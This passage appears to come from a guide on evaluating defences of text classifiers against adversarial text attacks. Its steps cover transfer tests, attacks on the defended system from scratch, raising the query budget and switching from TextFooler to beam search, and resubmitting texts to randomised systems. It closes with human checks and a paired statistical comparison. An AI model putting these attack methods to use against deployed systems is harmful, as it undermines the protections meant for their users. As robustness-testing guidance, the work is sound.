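3. Run a static test first, because it is cheap. Make the altered texts against one ordinary classifier, then give them to the defended model and to a second ordinary classifier with a different random start. Only the difference between those two scores is evidence for the defence. Leave out the items that the attack skipped.

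4. Attack the defended system from scratch, with the same rules for altering text as in the attack on the ordinary classifier. Include at least one kind of perturbation that played no part in training.

5. Increase the budget fourfold and run the attack again, until the success rate stops rising or the cost exceeds what a real attacker could afford. Report the success rate at each budget. If TextFooler runs out of words before it runs out of queries, switch to a search that can revise earlier changes, such as beam search.

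6. If the system's answers are random, submit each finished text at least 20 times. Report how often it fails on most draws and how often it fails at least once, since an attacker who can resubmit a text needs only one failure.

7. Check a sample of the altered texts with people, separately for the ordinary and defended models. A defence may force the attack to make larger changes, which are more likely to alter the right answer.

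8. Compare robust accuracy as well as attack success, because a defence that lowers clean accuracy leaves fewer answers to attack. For two defences tested on the same items, count the items that only one of them gets right. If one defence alone is right on 40 items and the other alone on 25, the difference is 15 and its standard error is about √65, or 8. That is slightly less than two standard errors, so it is not firm evidence that the first defence is better.
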